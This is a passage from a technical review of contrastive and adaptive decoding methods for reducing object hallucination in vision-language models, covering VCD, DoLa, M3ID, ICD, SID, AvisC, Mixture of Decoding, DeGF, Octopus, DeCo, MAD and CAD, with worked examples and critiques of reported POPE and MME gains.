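Adaptive strength helped captioning more than POPE, where the answer is a single "yes" or "no" and there are few unimportant words to protect. In captioning, steering with a fixed strength reduced hallucination but also made the models leave out more real objects. Adaptive strength reduced hallucination further and returned coverage to about its original level. The recovered coverage strengthens the evidence for adaptation, because shorter or vaguer captions could lower the hallucination rate but would not restore coverage. Part of the difference could still come from weaker steering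 on average, which could be tested by comparison with a fixed strength equal to the adaptive average.

The second run makes TLVS the slowest of these methods. Time per token rose from 31 to 64 milliseconds, although memory use increased by only about 1%.

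## Contrastive decoding with a static rule

Like TLVS, contrastive decoding usually needs two runs of the model for every token, one normal and one with the model or its input weakened so that it hallucinates more. The final logit of each candidate token $i$ is

$$z_i^{\text{final}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_i - \alpha\,z_i' = z_i + \alpha\,(z_i - z_i')$$

where $z_i$ is the normal logit, $z_i'$ the weakened one and $\alpha$ the strength of the contrast. Each token therefore gets a bonus proportional to what it loses in the weakened run. A token that scores just as well without the evidence gets nothing. Activation Steering Decoding, described above, uses the same formula.

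### From two models to one

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with two language models, one about a hundred times larger than the other. The goal was better stories and articles, not fewer hallucinations. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so a token that gets high probability mainly from the small model is probably a poor choice. In one example, the large model tended to repeat "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 10%, but contrasting the two models gave "1961" a much higher score. Human evaluators judging coherence preferred the contrastive text to text from top-p sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

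The original score was the large model's log-probability minus the small model's, with no extra weight on the large model. As $\alpha$ grows, the difference between the runs outweighs the normal logit, and the shared formula's ranking approaches that of the original score. Li and colleagues warn against using too weak a model for the subtraction, because one that predicts from only a few preceding words makes so many errors that they no longer resemble the large model's.

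They also noted that one model can fill both roles if one run gets less of the context. Context-aware decoding, which Wang and colleagues cover in their survey, compares runs with and without a supplied document. The visual methods make a similar comparison using an image.

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) took the weakened logits from an earlier layer of the same language model by applying the final output matrix to that layer's activations. They suspected that early layers favour words that merely sound right and that later layers add facts. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" had a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" became more likely in the later ones. Subtracting an early layer's logits therefore favours "Olympia". DoLa is usually adaptive, picking for each token the candidate layer whose predictions differ most from the final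 ones, but a variant called DoLa-static always uses the same layer.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA alongside the two-model method, with LLaMA-7B as the small model. The results for LLaMA-65B, in percent, are:

| | True | Informative | True\*Info | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 50.2 | 84.5 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
| Two-model contrast | 75.0 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 49.2 | 4.8 |

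The two-model contrast made the model refuse far more often, which raises the truthfulness score. DoLa made it refuse less often. False answers fell only from 49.8% to 45.7%, so most of DoLa's 14-point gain in True\*Info came from true answers replacing refusals. On LLaMA-7B, which rarely refused before, the gain looks more like a correction of errors. True answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%, and True\*Info from 26.9% to 40.8%.

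### How the visual methods weaken the second run

Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, attribute hallucination to language priors and to biased training data, in which some objects are very common or often occur together. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less likely and the model shifted towards "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models hallucinate more of the objects that are common in MSCOCO or often appear with a dining table. Subtracting the noisy run should therefore remove these biases. Leng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

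M3ID removes the image altogether. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, hypothesise that the image loses influence as the text grows. They compared LLaVA's next-token probabilities with and without the image and found that the difference shrank over the course of a caption, while invented objects became more frequent. M3ID therefore strengthens the contrast with the token's position $t$:

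$$\alpha_t = e^{\lambda t} - 1$$

With $\lambda = 0.02$, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.2 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. This schedule is the same for every input, but M3ID is not strictly static because it skips the correction when the model gives the next token a very high probability. Skipping it protects words that are obvious without the image, such as "butter" after "peanut".

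The same loss of influence also weakens the contrast. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRoPS* that if the image hardly affects the normal run late in a caption, removing it hardly changes the logits. M3ID's rising $\alpha$ can make up for this, but it also magnifies any irrelevant differences between the runs. In one example from *CRoPS*, M3ID's description of a snowy landscape ends with a cow that isn't in the picture. To address this, *CRoPS* hides both the image and the most important words of the text from the weakened run.

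Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) leaves the image unchanged and puts a misleading instruction before the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector." In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attribute hallucination to poor alignment between image and text. In InstructBLIP, one of the models they used, the module that connects image and text reads the instruction while extracting image features, so a misleading instruction can also distort the visual information. Encouraging prefixes also increased hallucination, which suggests that some of the increase comes from adding text, regardless of its content.

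ICD uses $z - \lambda z'$, without the extra weight on the normal logits. When $\lambda = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, greedy decoding chooses the same token with either this formula or the shared one, so $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Sampling with this $\lambda$ is equivalent to sampling from the shared formula at temperature $1+\alpha$, which spreads the probabilities out more.

Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) leaves the image and the instruction unchanged. Instead, after an early layer (the third in LLaVA-1.5), the weakened run keeps only the 10% of image tokens that receive the least attention, and it selects them again for each new word. If the question is about a cup, the remaining tokens mostly show the background. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that noise and misleading instructions often lead to aimless errors, or to a refusal when the task is to describe an image. They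 want the weakened run to make errors that fit the scene, which they attribute to the tokens that receive little attention. In their tests, discarding every image token after the first layer worked less well than keeping a few.

AvisC does nearly the reverse. Its weakened run keeps only the image tokens whose attention is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and sets the rest to zero. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, call the high-attention tokens "blind tokens", because models concentrate on a few tokens even when the image is the same everywhere. They hypothesise that this attention crowds out details elsewhere. They also use a larger $\alpha$, 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 for InstructBLIP.

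Chen and colleagues, who developed Mixture of Decoding, note that SID and AvisC take opposite positions on highly attended tokens. The evidence for each also seems to conflict. Huo and colleagues found that models keep most of their ability with only the highly attended tokens, but fall to nearly 50% accuracy on yes/no questions with only the poorly attended ones. Woo and colleagues found that removing the highly attended tokens barely changes the logits, while removing all the others often leaves "yes" and "no" about equally likely. Both findings could be right if much of the useful information is in moderately attended tokens, which both methods discard in their weakened runs. The two methods also measure attention in different layers, so they may rank the tokens differently.

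Chen and colleagues object that AvisC subtracts useful information when the model is already attending to the right part of the image. Their method therefore adds the second set of logits when the two runs agree and subtracts it when they disagree.

### When subtraction favours the true answer

All these methods assume that the weakened run favours the false candidate more than the normal run does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, turn this assumption into an exact condition. Let $A$ be a true candidate for the next token and $B$ a false one. Subtracting the final logit of $B$ from that of $A$ gives

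$$z_A^{\text{final}} - z_B^{\text{final}} = (z_A - z_B) + \alpha\,\big[(z_A - z_A') - (z_B - z_B')\big]$$

The first bracket on the right is $A$'s original lead, which is negative if the model is about to make a mistake. The square bracket is the amount $A$ loses when the input is weakened minus the amount $B$ loses. $A$ therefore gains on $B$ only if it loses more than $B$ does, and it overtakes $B$ only if that gain is larger than $B$'s original lead.

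Suppose that a photograph shows a napkin but no fork, and that the normal logits are 2.0 for "napkin" ($A$) and 2.2 for "fork" ($B$). The result at $\alpha = 1$ depends on the weakened logits:

| | Weakened $A$ | Weakened $B$ | $A$ loses | $B$ loses | Final $A$ | Final $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Gain too small | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
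| Error made worse | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

In the top row, the model favors "fork" because forks often lie beside plates. Noise hides the napkin but leaves this association intact, so the score for "napkin" falls by 1.5 and the score for "fork" by only 0.2. If these are the only two candidates, contrastive decoding raises the probability of "napkin" from 45% to 75%.

In the middle row, the weakened run still gives "napkin" a fairly high logit. The contrast helps, but $\alpha$ would have to exceed 2 to change the answer. Huo and colleagues report that this is common with noise and misleading instructions, since the weakened run often still ranks the right answer first.

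The bottom row differs from the top one only in the weakened logit of "fork". Perhaps a fold in the napkin looks like a fork. The error then comes from the image, and noise that hides the fold also removes the evidence for the fork. Subtraction counts this loss as visual support for "fork", and the probability of "napkin" falls from 45% to 33%. Raising $\alpha$ would make it fall further. In their paper on Mixture of Decoding, Chen and colleagues similarly fault VCD and M3ID for blaming language priors and neglecting errors that the image causes.

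On yes/no questions, the two candidates are "yes" and "no". If a noisy image makes the model more likely to answer "no" whatever the question, subtracting the noisy run's scores pushes every answer towards "yes", like the small "yes" bonus in the POPE example above.

A decoder can't check the condition while generating text, because the check requires knowing which candidate is true. How often the condition holds depends on the method. *CONCOR* reports that, on single-answer multiple-choice questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the contrast favoured the true object over the false ones, on average, in 41.6% of cases with VCD, 74.7% with SID, 93.6% with ICD and 98.3% with AvisC.

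Another way to meet the condition is to edit the image. Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, used an image-editing model to insert the object named in the question. If the question is about a fork and the photograph contains none, the edited version should make the weakened run favour "yes", so subtracting it lowers "yes". If there was already a fork, the edit should change little. This gave the largest gains for InstructBLIP on POPE and MME but only a minor gain for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. Lee and colleagues also tried noise, no image and a very blurry image, and found that the best choice varied with the model and the benchmark.

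### The adaptive plausibility constraint

Subtraction can also promote tokens that make no sense. Li and colleagues give the example of "NetMessage", to which their large model assigned a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and their small model $8 \times 10^{-14}$. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is about 37,500, so "NetMessage" had a higher contrastive score than any sensible continuation.

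The opposite problem affects words that are easy to predict. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" in two, and after the first part, both models gave the second part a probability of about 99%. The difference between their log-probabilities was therefore close to zero, and worse continuations scored higher.

Li and colleagues solved both problems with the adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps a token $i$ only if

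$$p_i \ge \beta \max_j p_j$$

where $p$ is the probability in the normal run and $\beta$ is usually 0.1. All other tokens get a final probability of zero. If the top token has a probability of 60%, the others need at least 6% to stay. If it has 99%, as in "unicorn", no other token can reach the required 9.9%, and the contrast has no effect. DoLa, VCD, ICD and SID all use this filter.

The shared formula gives the normal logits extra weight, so a token like "NetMessage" is unlikely to rank first. At $\alpha = 1$, however, its weight before the probabilities are rescaled is still higher than in ordinary decoding by the same factor of 37,500. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so many small increases can add up under sampling. Huo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with and without the constraint on POPE's adversarial split, using MSCOCO images. Ordinary sampling was 78.7% accurate.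 VCD reached 80.9% with the constraint but only 76.2% without it. Removing the constraint lowered ICD's accuracy from 79.1% to 75.4%, and SID's by only 0.4 points. The constraint can therefore account for much of a method's apparent benefit under sampling. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues this for captions.

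The constraint is "adaptive" only in that the number of tokens that pass the filter changes with the model's confidence, much as in top-p sampling. Every surviving token gets the same formula with the same $\alpha$, whether the image was clear or misleading. When the model is confident enough that only one token survives, the contrast has no effect, whether or not that token is correct.

This also prevents the method from correcting confident hallucinations. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token can be chosen only if its normal logit is within 2.3 of the highest. If the model gives the hallucinated "fork" 95% and the correct "napkin" 3%, the filter removes "napkin" before the subtraction, so the method can't choose it at any value of $\alpha$.

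## Mixture of Decoding and other adaptive decoding rules

Subtracting a second run's token scores helps only if that run favours the false candidate more than the normal run does, but a static rule subtracts them in every case. Adaptive rules subtract, add or ignore these scores for each token or question, often depending on how closely the two runs agree.

### How Mixture of Decoding works

Mixture of Decoding (MoD), the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a second run much like AvisC's, but adds it when the two runs agree:

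1. MoD takes the attention that the last input token gives to each image token and averages it over all layers and heads.
2. It keeps the 20% of image tokens with the highest average attention and sets the rest to zero.
3. The model computes the next token twice, once with all image tokens (logits $z$, probabilities $p$) and once with only the attended ones (logits $z'$, probabilities $q$).
4. MoD measures how much $p$ and $q$ differ, and adds or subtracts $z'$ accordingly.

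The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

KL is the divergence that TLVS uses to set its steering strength. The Jensen–Shannon version is zero when the two runs match and at most 0.69. The rule is then

$$z^{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} z + 4z' & \text{if } \mathrm{JS}(p,q) \le 0.05\\ 2z - z' & \text{if } \mathrm{JS}(p,q) > 0.05\end{cases}$$

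The second line is ordinary contrastive decoding with $\alpha = 1$. MoD also applies the adaptive plausibility constraint with $\beta = 0.5$, so it keeps only tokens at least half as probable as the top token. Chen and colleagues use the same settings for all models and tasks.

### Agreement as a sign of correct attention

Chen and colleagues treat agreement between the predictions made with all the image tokens and with only the attended 20% as a sign that the attention was correct. If the attended tokens contain the evidence for the answer, removing the other 80% should change little. If the model attended to the wrong part of the image, the other tokens may contain evidence against its answer, and removing them should change the prediction.

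Their measurements on LLaVA-1.5 support part of this reasoning. On POPE, correct answers mostly had low divergence, while hallucinated answers were spread over a long tail of higher values. In captions, the correlation between divergence and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> was 0.85.

But divergence also depends on the model's confidence. Raising the lead of "yes" over "no" by one logit increases a 50% probability of "yes" to 73%, but a 98% probability only to 99.3%. Uncertain answers are therefore more sensitive to any change in the image, and they are also more likely to be wrong. These two effects could produce much of the correlation even if the attended tokens had no special role. A second run with a random 20% of the tokens would test this, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

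Subtraction may also fail to correct a detected error. If a folded napkin is identified as a fork in both runs, their outputs will agree, and MoD will make the mistake more likely.

### When both runs answer "yes"

Suppose that a user asks whether there is a fork in a photograph, and that the normal run gives "yes" a probability of 60%. The result depends on the attended run:

| "Yes" in the attended run | Divergence | MoD's action | "Yes" in the output |
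|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | Add | 88.4% |
| 80% | 0.024 | Add | 99.7% |
| 87% | 0.049 | Add | almost 100% |
| 88% | 0.053 | Subtract | 23.5% |
| 95% | 0.097 | Subtract | 10.6% |

In the normal run, the logit of "yes" is 0.405 higher than that of "no". If the attended run gives "yes" a probability of 80%, its logit difference is 1.386, and adding gives $0.405 + 4 \times 1.386 = 5.95$, or a 99.7% probability of "yes". If the attended run gives "yes" 95%, its logit difference is 2.944, and subtracting gives $2 \times 0.405 - 2.944 = -2.13$, or 10.6%.

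Both runs give "yes" a higher probability than "no" in every row, but MoD's output is probably "no" in the last two. Because of the threshold, one more percentage point in the attended run changes the output from a near-certain "yes" to a probable "no".

The reversal corrects an error if the attended tokens show something that only looks like a fork and the rest of the image makes this clear. It introduces an error if the model has detected a real fork and the other tokens only lowered its confidence.

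The plausibility constraint limits how often this can happen. If the normal run gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, the constraint keeps "no" because it has more than half the probability of "yes". Once the normal run gives "yes" a probability above two thirds, the constraint removes "no" and the output is always "yes". On questions with two possible answers, MoD can therefore reverse the normal run's preference only when that preference is weak, and otherwise gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

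### What the adaptive choice adds

MoD improves on ordinary sampling across several benchmarks. On POPE's adversarial split with MSCOCO images, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 79.7%. Recall also rose, and the share of absent objects that the model said were present fell from about 35% to 29%, so the gain did not come from saying "yes" more often.

The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 42.6%, and the captions mentioned slightly more of the real objects. LLaVA-NEXT's share fell only from 35.8% to 33.6%, a difference of 11 captions out of 500. AMBER scores rose by 3.9 points for LLaVA-1.5, 1.8 for Qwen-VL and 4.2 for LLaVA-NEXT.

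To find out what the adaptive choice contributes, Chen and colleagues also ran MoD with the threshold set so that it always added or always subtracted. These are total scores on the four MME categories:

| | Sampling | Always adding | Always subtracting | MoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 510.0 | 615.0 | 620.0 | 638.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 581.7 | 603.3 | 603.3 | 613.3 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 595.0 | 638.3 | 633.3 | 653.3 |

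The better static rule, either always adding or always subtracting, gives 110 of MoD's 128.3-point gain on LLaVA-1.5, about two thirds of the gain on Qwen-VL and three quarters on LLaVA-NEXT. Choosing between adding and subtracting contributes the remaining 18.3, 10.0 and 15.0 points, respectively. As few as four, two and three of the 240 questions could account for these differences, and each score comes from a single random seed.

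The advantage held at other thresholds. Between 0.02 and 0.08, MoD's average score was 14.0 points above the better static rule on LLaVA-1.5, 8.6 on Qwen-VL and 10.0 on LLaVA-NEXT. But all these runs used the same questions.

MoD's advantage depended on the share of image tokens it keeps. When Chen and colleagues kept 10% or 15% instead of 20%, LLaVA-1.5 scored 615.0 and 616.7, slightly below the static subtraction in the table. Its colour score was 175 with the chosen settings and between 150 and 160 with every other token share or value of $\beta$ they tried. They describe MoD as insensitive to its settings, which is fair when MoD is compared with sampling, but these differences in score are as large as its lead over the static rules.

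MoD also has trouble with questions about position. Qwen-VL's score in this category fell from 113.3 to 103.3, and on LLaVA-1.5 MoD scored higher than sampling but lower than AvisC. Chen and colleagues suspect that setting most image tokens to zero removes information about where things are. The two static rules use the same reduced image and also scored 103.3 on Qwen-VL, which fits this explanation. LLaVA-NEXT, which processes images at a higher resolution, did not lose points.

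The second run nearly doubles the time MoD needs to generate text.

### Adding logits lowers the temperature

MoD's adding rule can raise scores even when the second run contains no new information. If the two runs nearly match, $z'$ is close to $z$, and

$$z + 4z' \approx 5z$$

Multiplying all logits by five has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, this raises the probability of "Canberra" from 67% to 99%. It also raises "yes" from 60% to 88.4% in the first row of the fork example, where the attended run is identical to the normal one.

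The baseline samples at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off, so it often picks a lower-probability answer. Always adding the two runs' outputs should therefore beat the baseline on most questions the model tends to get right, even if the second run were an exact copy of the first.

When the two runs match, subtraction does not sharpen the output distribution, since $2z - z = z$, but the plausibility constraint has a similar effect by removing the weaker answer. This could explain why always adding and always subtracting the same logits give LLaVA-1.5 almost the same score. If most of the benefit came from the attended run, adding and subtracting its logits should produce more different scores.

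A fair test would compare MoD with greedy decoding, or with sampling at a temperature of 0.2 under the same constraint. Chen and colleagues report neither comparison, even in their appendices. Yin and colleagues report a greedy score of 605.0 for LLaVA-1.5 on the same MME categories, which is close to Chen and colleagues' 615.0 for always adding. That comparison is rough because the two groups' sampling baselines differ by about 55 points.

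### Checking the answer against a generated image

*Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeGF, which uses a similar rule with a different second run. The vision-language model answers once, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates a picture from that answer. The vision-language model then answers again, using both the original photograph and the generated picture at every token. If the divergence is below 0.1, DeGF adds the logits from the generated picture with a weight of 3. Otherwise it subtracts them with a weight of 1.

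This second run is more clearly connected to hallucination than MoD's. As with OSGA's generative anchor, the generated picture should reproduce any object hallucinated in the first answer, so subtracting the second run's logits makes that object less likely. In 1,000 captions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63 between the similarity of the two images and the rate of hallucinated objects.

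They also tested the static versions on LLaVA-1.5:

| | Sampling | Always subtracting | Always adding | DeGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 562.5 | 622.5 | 638.3 | 644.4 |
| POPE accuracy, random split | 83.1% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Captions with a hallucinated object | 26.2% | 21.0% | 21.6% | 18.4% |

On MME, the adaptive choice scores 6.1 points higher than the better static rule, a gain smaller than the 9.2-point standard deviation of DeGF's score across three random seeds. The adaptive choice helps more in captioning, where it accounts for a third of the improvement, although the difference is only 13 of 500 captions.

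RITUAL always adds the logits from a randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copy of the photograph, also with a weight of 3, and even this helps. It reached 88.9% on POPE's random split, almost the same as DeGF's score. On the harder adversarial split, DeGF scored 81.6% and RITUAL 78.8%, which suggests that DeGF's generated picture helps when the question is about an object that often appears in scenes like the one shown.

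Zhang and colleagues include the greedy baseline that the MoD paper lacks. With greedy decoding, DeGF raised accuracy on POPE's random split from 87.7% to 89.4%, a gain of 1.7 points instead of 5.9. DeGF also made the model answer "yes" less often. The share of absent objects that it wrongly said were present fell from 11.7% to 4.9%, but recall also fell, from 87.1% to 83.7%.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods directly on LLaVA-1.5 and measured MME scores of 643.3 for DeGF and 638.3 for MoD. DeGF takes 13.9 seconds per caption, compared with 3.4 for ordinary decoding and 6.9 for VCD. Using fewer image-generation steps and a shorter first answer reduced DeGF's time to 10.2 seconds with little loss of quality.

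### Learning which contrast to use

MoD and DeGF each run the model a second time and choose how to use the output. *Octopus* (Suo, Zhang et al., 2025) instead trains a small transformer to choose among existing methods. At every token, this transformer takes the model's hidden activations as input and selects VCD, M3ID, AvisC or no contrast.

The best choice at each token is unknown, so Suo and colleagues used whole captions for training. For each image, they generated ten captions with random sequences of choices, then used CHAIR to sort the sequences into better and worse ones. They trained the selector on 10,000 such preferences to make the better sequences more likely, and left the vision-language model unchanged.

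They argue that different tokens have different causes of hallucination. In their tests, only about 10% of samples improved with every one of the three contrastive methods, while about 60% improved with some methods but not others. They also tried combinations of methods on the first three hallucinated nouns in each caption, and the best combination beat any single method. This second result is weak evidence, because the best of many combinations, chosen after seeing the results, would look good even if the differences were random.

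The comparison with a random choice is more convincing. On AMBER captions from LLaVA-1.5, the results were:

| | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned | Share of real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 8.0% | 44.5% |
| Random choice at each token | 6.9% | 46.2% |
| M3ID, the best single method | 6.0% | 48.9% |
| Octopus | 4.8% | 49.2% |

Mixing the methods at random was worse than using M3ID alone, so Octopus's advantage comes from how it chooses among methods rather than from having several available. Part of that advantage could come from the option of using no contrast, which the random version did not have. Octopus's captions also mentioned more real objects.

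On POPE with MSCOCO images, Octopus raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 82.0% to 85.8%, while AvisC reached 83.4%. Its lead over AvisC was smaller on InstructBLIP (84.8% versus 84.0%). Unlike MoD, Octopus needs training data that lists the objects in each image, and it needed a separate training set for yes/no questions.

### Adding an earlier layer's prediction

DeCo doesn't need a second run of the model, because it takes its second set of logits from an earlier layer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM Can See?*, suspect that models often recognise an object correctly, but that language priors override this in the last layers. They trained probes to detect whether an object was in the image, and these were about 80% accurate even for objects that the model had hallucinated. Words for real objects often had a high probability between layers 20 and 28, but ended up less probable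 than a hallucinated word in the final layer.

DeCo first lists the most probable next tokens in the final layer. It then looks for the layer between 20 and 28 that gives any of these candidates the highest probability, and adds that layer's logits to the final ones:

$$z^{\text{final}} = z^{N} + \alpha\,p_{\max}\,z^{A}$$

Here $N$ is the final layer, $A$ is the selected earlier layer and $p_{\max}$ is the candidate's probability at layer $A$. The correction is therefore weaker when that probability is low. In one example, a model describing a skateboarder is about to mention a car in the background that isn't in the image. DeCo makes it choose "tree", another of the candidates, instead.

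DeCo does nearly the reverse of DoLa, which subtracts an earlier layer's logits. Both methods could work, since DeCo uses later layers than DoLa and uses them to recover visual information instead of facts. But the earlier layer DeCo relies on is not always reliable. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the most probable candidate in layers 20 to 28 was the true one only 62% of the time.

With greedy decoding, DeCo reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 37.8%, and InstructBLIP's from 58.8% to 41.2%. It raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE from 82.2 to 86.7. A lower temperature cannot explain these gains, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change which token greedy decoding picks. DeCo takes only about 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding.

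### Weighting sound and video by the question

Models that process both sound and video can confuse the two. If a video shows a hammer, for example, the model may wrongly report the sound of hammering. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, CVPR 2026) makes the contrast depend on which input the question concerns. The method first prompts the model to state whether the question requires audio, video or both. The probabilities of these three replies, multiplied by 2.5, set the strengths of the corresponding contrasts. If the model gives "audio" 80% and the other two 10% each, the audio contrast has a strength of 2 and the others 0.25 each.

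For every token, the model then runs with both inputs, with each one alone, and with neither. MAD combines the four sets of logits using weights that depend on the question and stay the same for the whole answer.

On CMM, a benchmark for this kind of confusion, MAD raised VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.3% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's from 72.7% to 81.4%. Chung and colleagues set the temperature to 0 throughout, so these gains don't come from sharpening either. With equal weights for every question, VideoLLaMA2-AV scored 79.4%, so this static version provides about three quarters of the gain, as in MoD's tests. Using only the contrast for the most likely reply scored lower, at 78.7%, perhaps because it discards useful information when the model misjudges the question.

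Combining inputs can help or harm an answer, and knowing which input matters does not show which happened. *CAD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 800 CMM questions. The run with both inputs was wrong in 4.5% of the cases where the audio-only and video-only runs were both right, and right in 8.7% of the cases where both were wrong. A difference between runs can therefore mean that the inputs interfered with each other or that they supplied complementary evidence.

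CAD starts from MAD's weights and changes them only if the three runs' probabilities differ enough and their answers conflict. If the two single-input runs agree on an answer and the combined run gives a different one, CAD shifts weight towards the single-input runs. Deng and colleagues report that CAD beat ordinary decoding by 14.1 points on CMM and 8.0 points on AVHBench, a similar benchmark, and that it also beat MAD on both.

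A similar check would stop MoD from subtracting when both runs say "yes", as in the fork example, but it would also stop MoD from correcting a "yes" that both runs got wrong.

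## Whether contrastive decoding gains come from the contrast

Much of contrastive decoding's gain on POPE would appear without any contrast. Three research groups found that these methods also make models say "yes" more often and stop them from sampling unlikely words, and that either change alone can raise a score. The groups agree that VCD, which subtracts the model's predictions for a noisy image, adds nothing reliable beyond these effects, but they disagree about ICD, which subtracts predictions made with a misleading instruction, and SID, which subtracts predictions made with fewer image tokens.

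### More "yes" answers without a second run

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang attribute the shift towards "yes" to the weakened run, which leans towards "no". On POPE's random MSCOCO split, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of questions with clean images, 28.2% with VCD's noisy images and 23.6% with SID's reduced image tokens.

They conclude that noise makes the model overlook objects instead of inventing them. In one example, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As the noise increased, its count fell to three, two and then zero. The noisy runs did not reproduce the error, and VCD's final answer was still four.

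Stronger noise makes the shift toward "yes" larger. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), a run with 999 steps of added noise answered "yes" to 0.3% of POPE's questions. Subtracting this run's output scores at $\alpha = 1$ raised the share of "yes" answers from 42.1% to 57.8% and lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 83.2%. F1 fell only from 84.7 to 84.4, but calculated from these figures, the model said that about 25% of absent objects were present, up from about 6%.

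To test whether extra "yes" answers are enough to raise the score, Yin, Si and Wang built two sham methods that have no second run. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. The table shows POPE accuracy on MSCOCO images with greedy decoding:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | Qwen-VL, random | LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial |
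|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 82.3% |
| Added prompt | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% | 83.7% |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 83.6% |

On the random split, answering "yes" whenever "yes" and "no" were nearly tied beat both contrastive methods on all three models. This rule helps only when a model answers "no" too often. On GQA's adversarial split, where LLaVA-1.5-7B already answers "yes" too often, it lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%, a larger drop than VCD's.

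The test shows that higher POPE accuracy is poor evidence of better recognition. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination, because VCD and the sham method could reach the same score in different ways.

### What the plausibility constraint adds

Many papers report contrastive decoding's gains over sampling. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) notes that this applies to VCD's original results, including a 5.8-point rise in LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the random split. Under sampling, the adaptive plausibility constraint raises accuracy even without a contrast. For example, LLaVA gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2% when asked about a cell phone that was not in the picture. With $\beta = 0.1$, the constraint keeps only answers with at least a tenth of the top answer's probability,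 here 9.12%, so it removes "yes", which sampling could otherwise have picked.

Yin, Si and Wang ran sampling with the constraint alone. These are accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding added for comparison:

| | MSCOCO, random | MSCOCO, adversarial | GQA, random | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 80.2% | 83.8% | 75.1% |
| Constraint only | 85.4% | 81.8% | 85.4% | 76.3% |
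| ICD | 85.4% | 81.8% | 85.2% | 75.8% |
| SID | 86.6% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 76.3% |
| VCD | 87.8% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| Greedy, no contrast | 87.1% | 83.6% | 89.4% | 80.9% |

The constraint alone does at least as well as ICD in every column. VCD's larger gain on the random MSCOCO split came with a rise in "yes" answers from 39.8% to 46.4%. That split is the only column where any contrastive method beats plain greedy decoding.

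ICD's accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers match those of the constraint alone to one decimal place on all six splits from MSCOCO and A-OKVQA (another image dataset). Either ICD's contrast changed almost nothing on this model, or the paper lists the same runs twice by mistake.

The researchers' claim that the constraint turns sampling into near-greedy decoding is only partly true at the usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$. With two possible answers, this setting removes an answer only if its probability is below about 9%, so a wrong answer with a probability of 20% can still be sampled. In the table, the constraint closes about half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on MSCOCO and less than a third on GQA.

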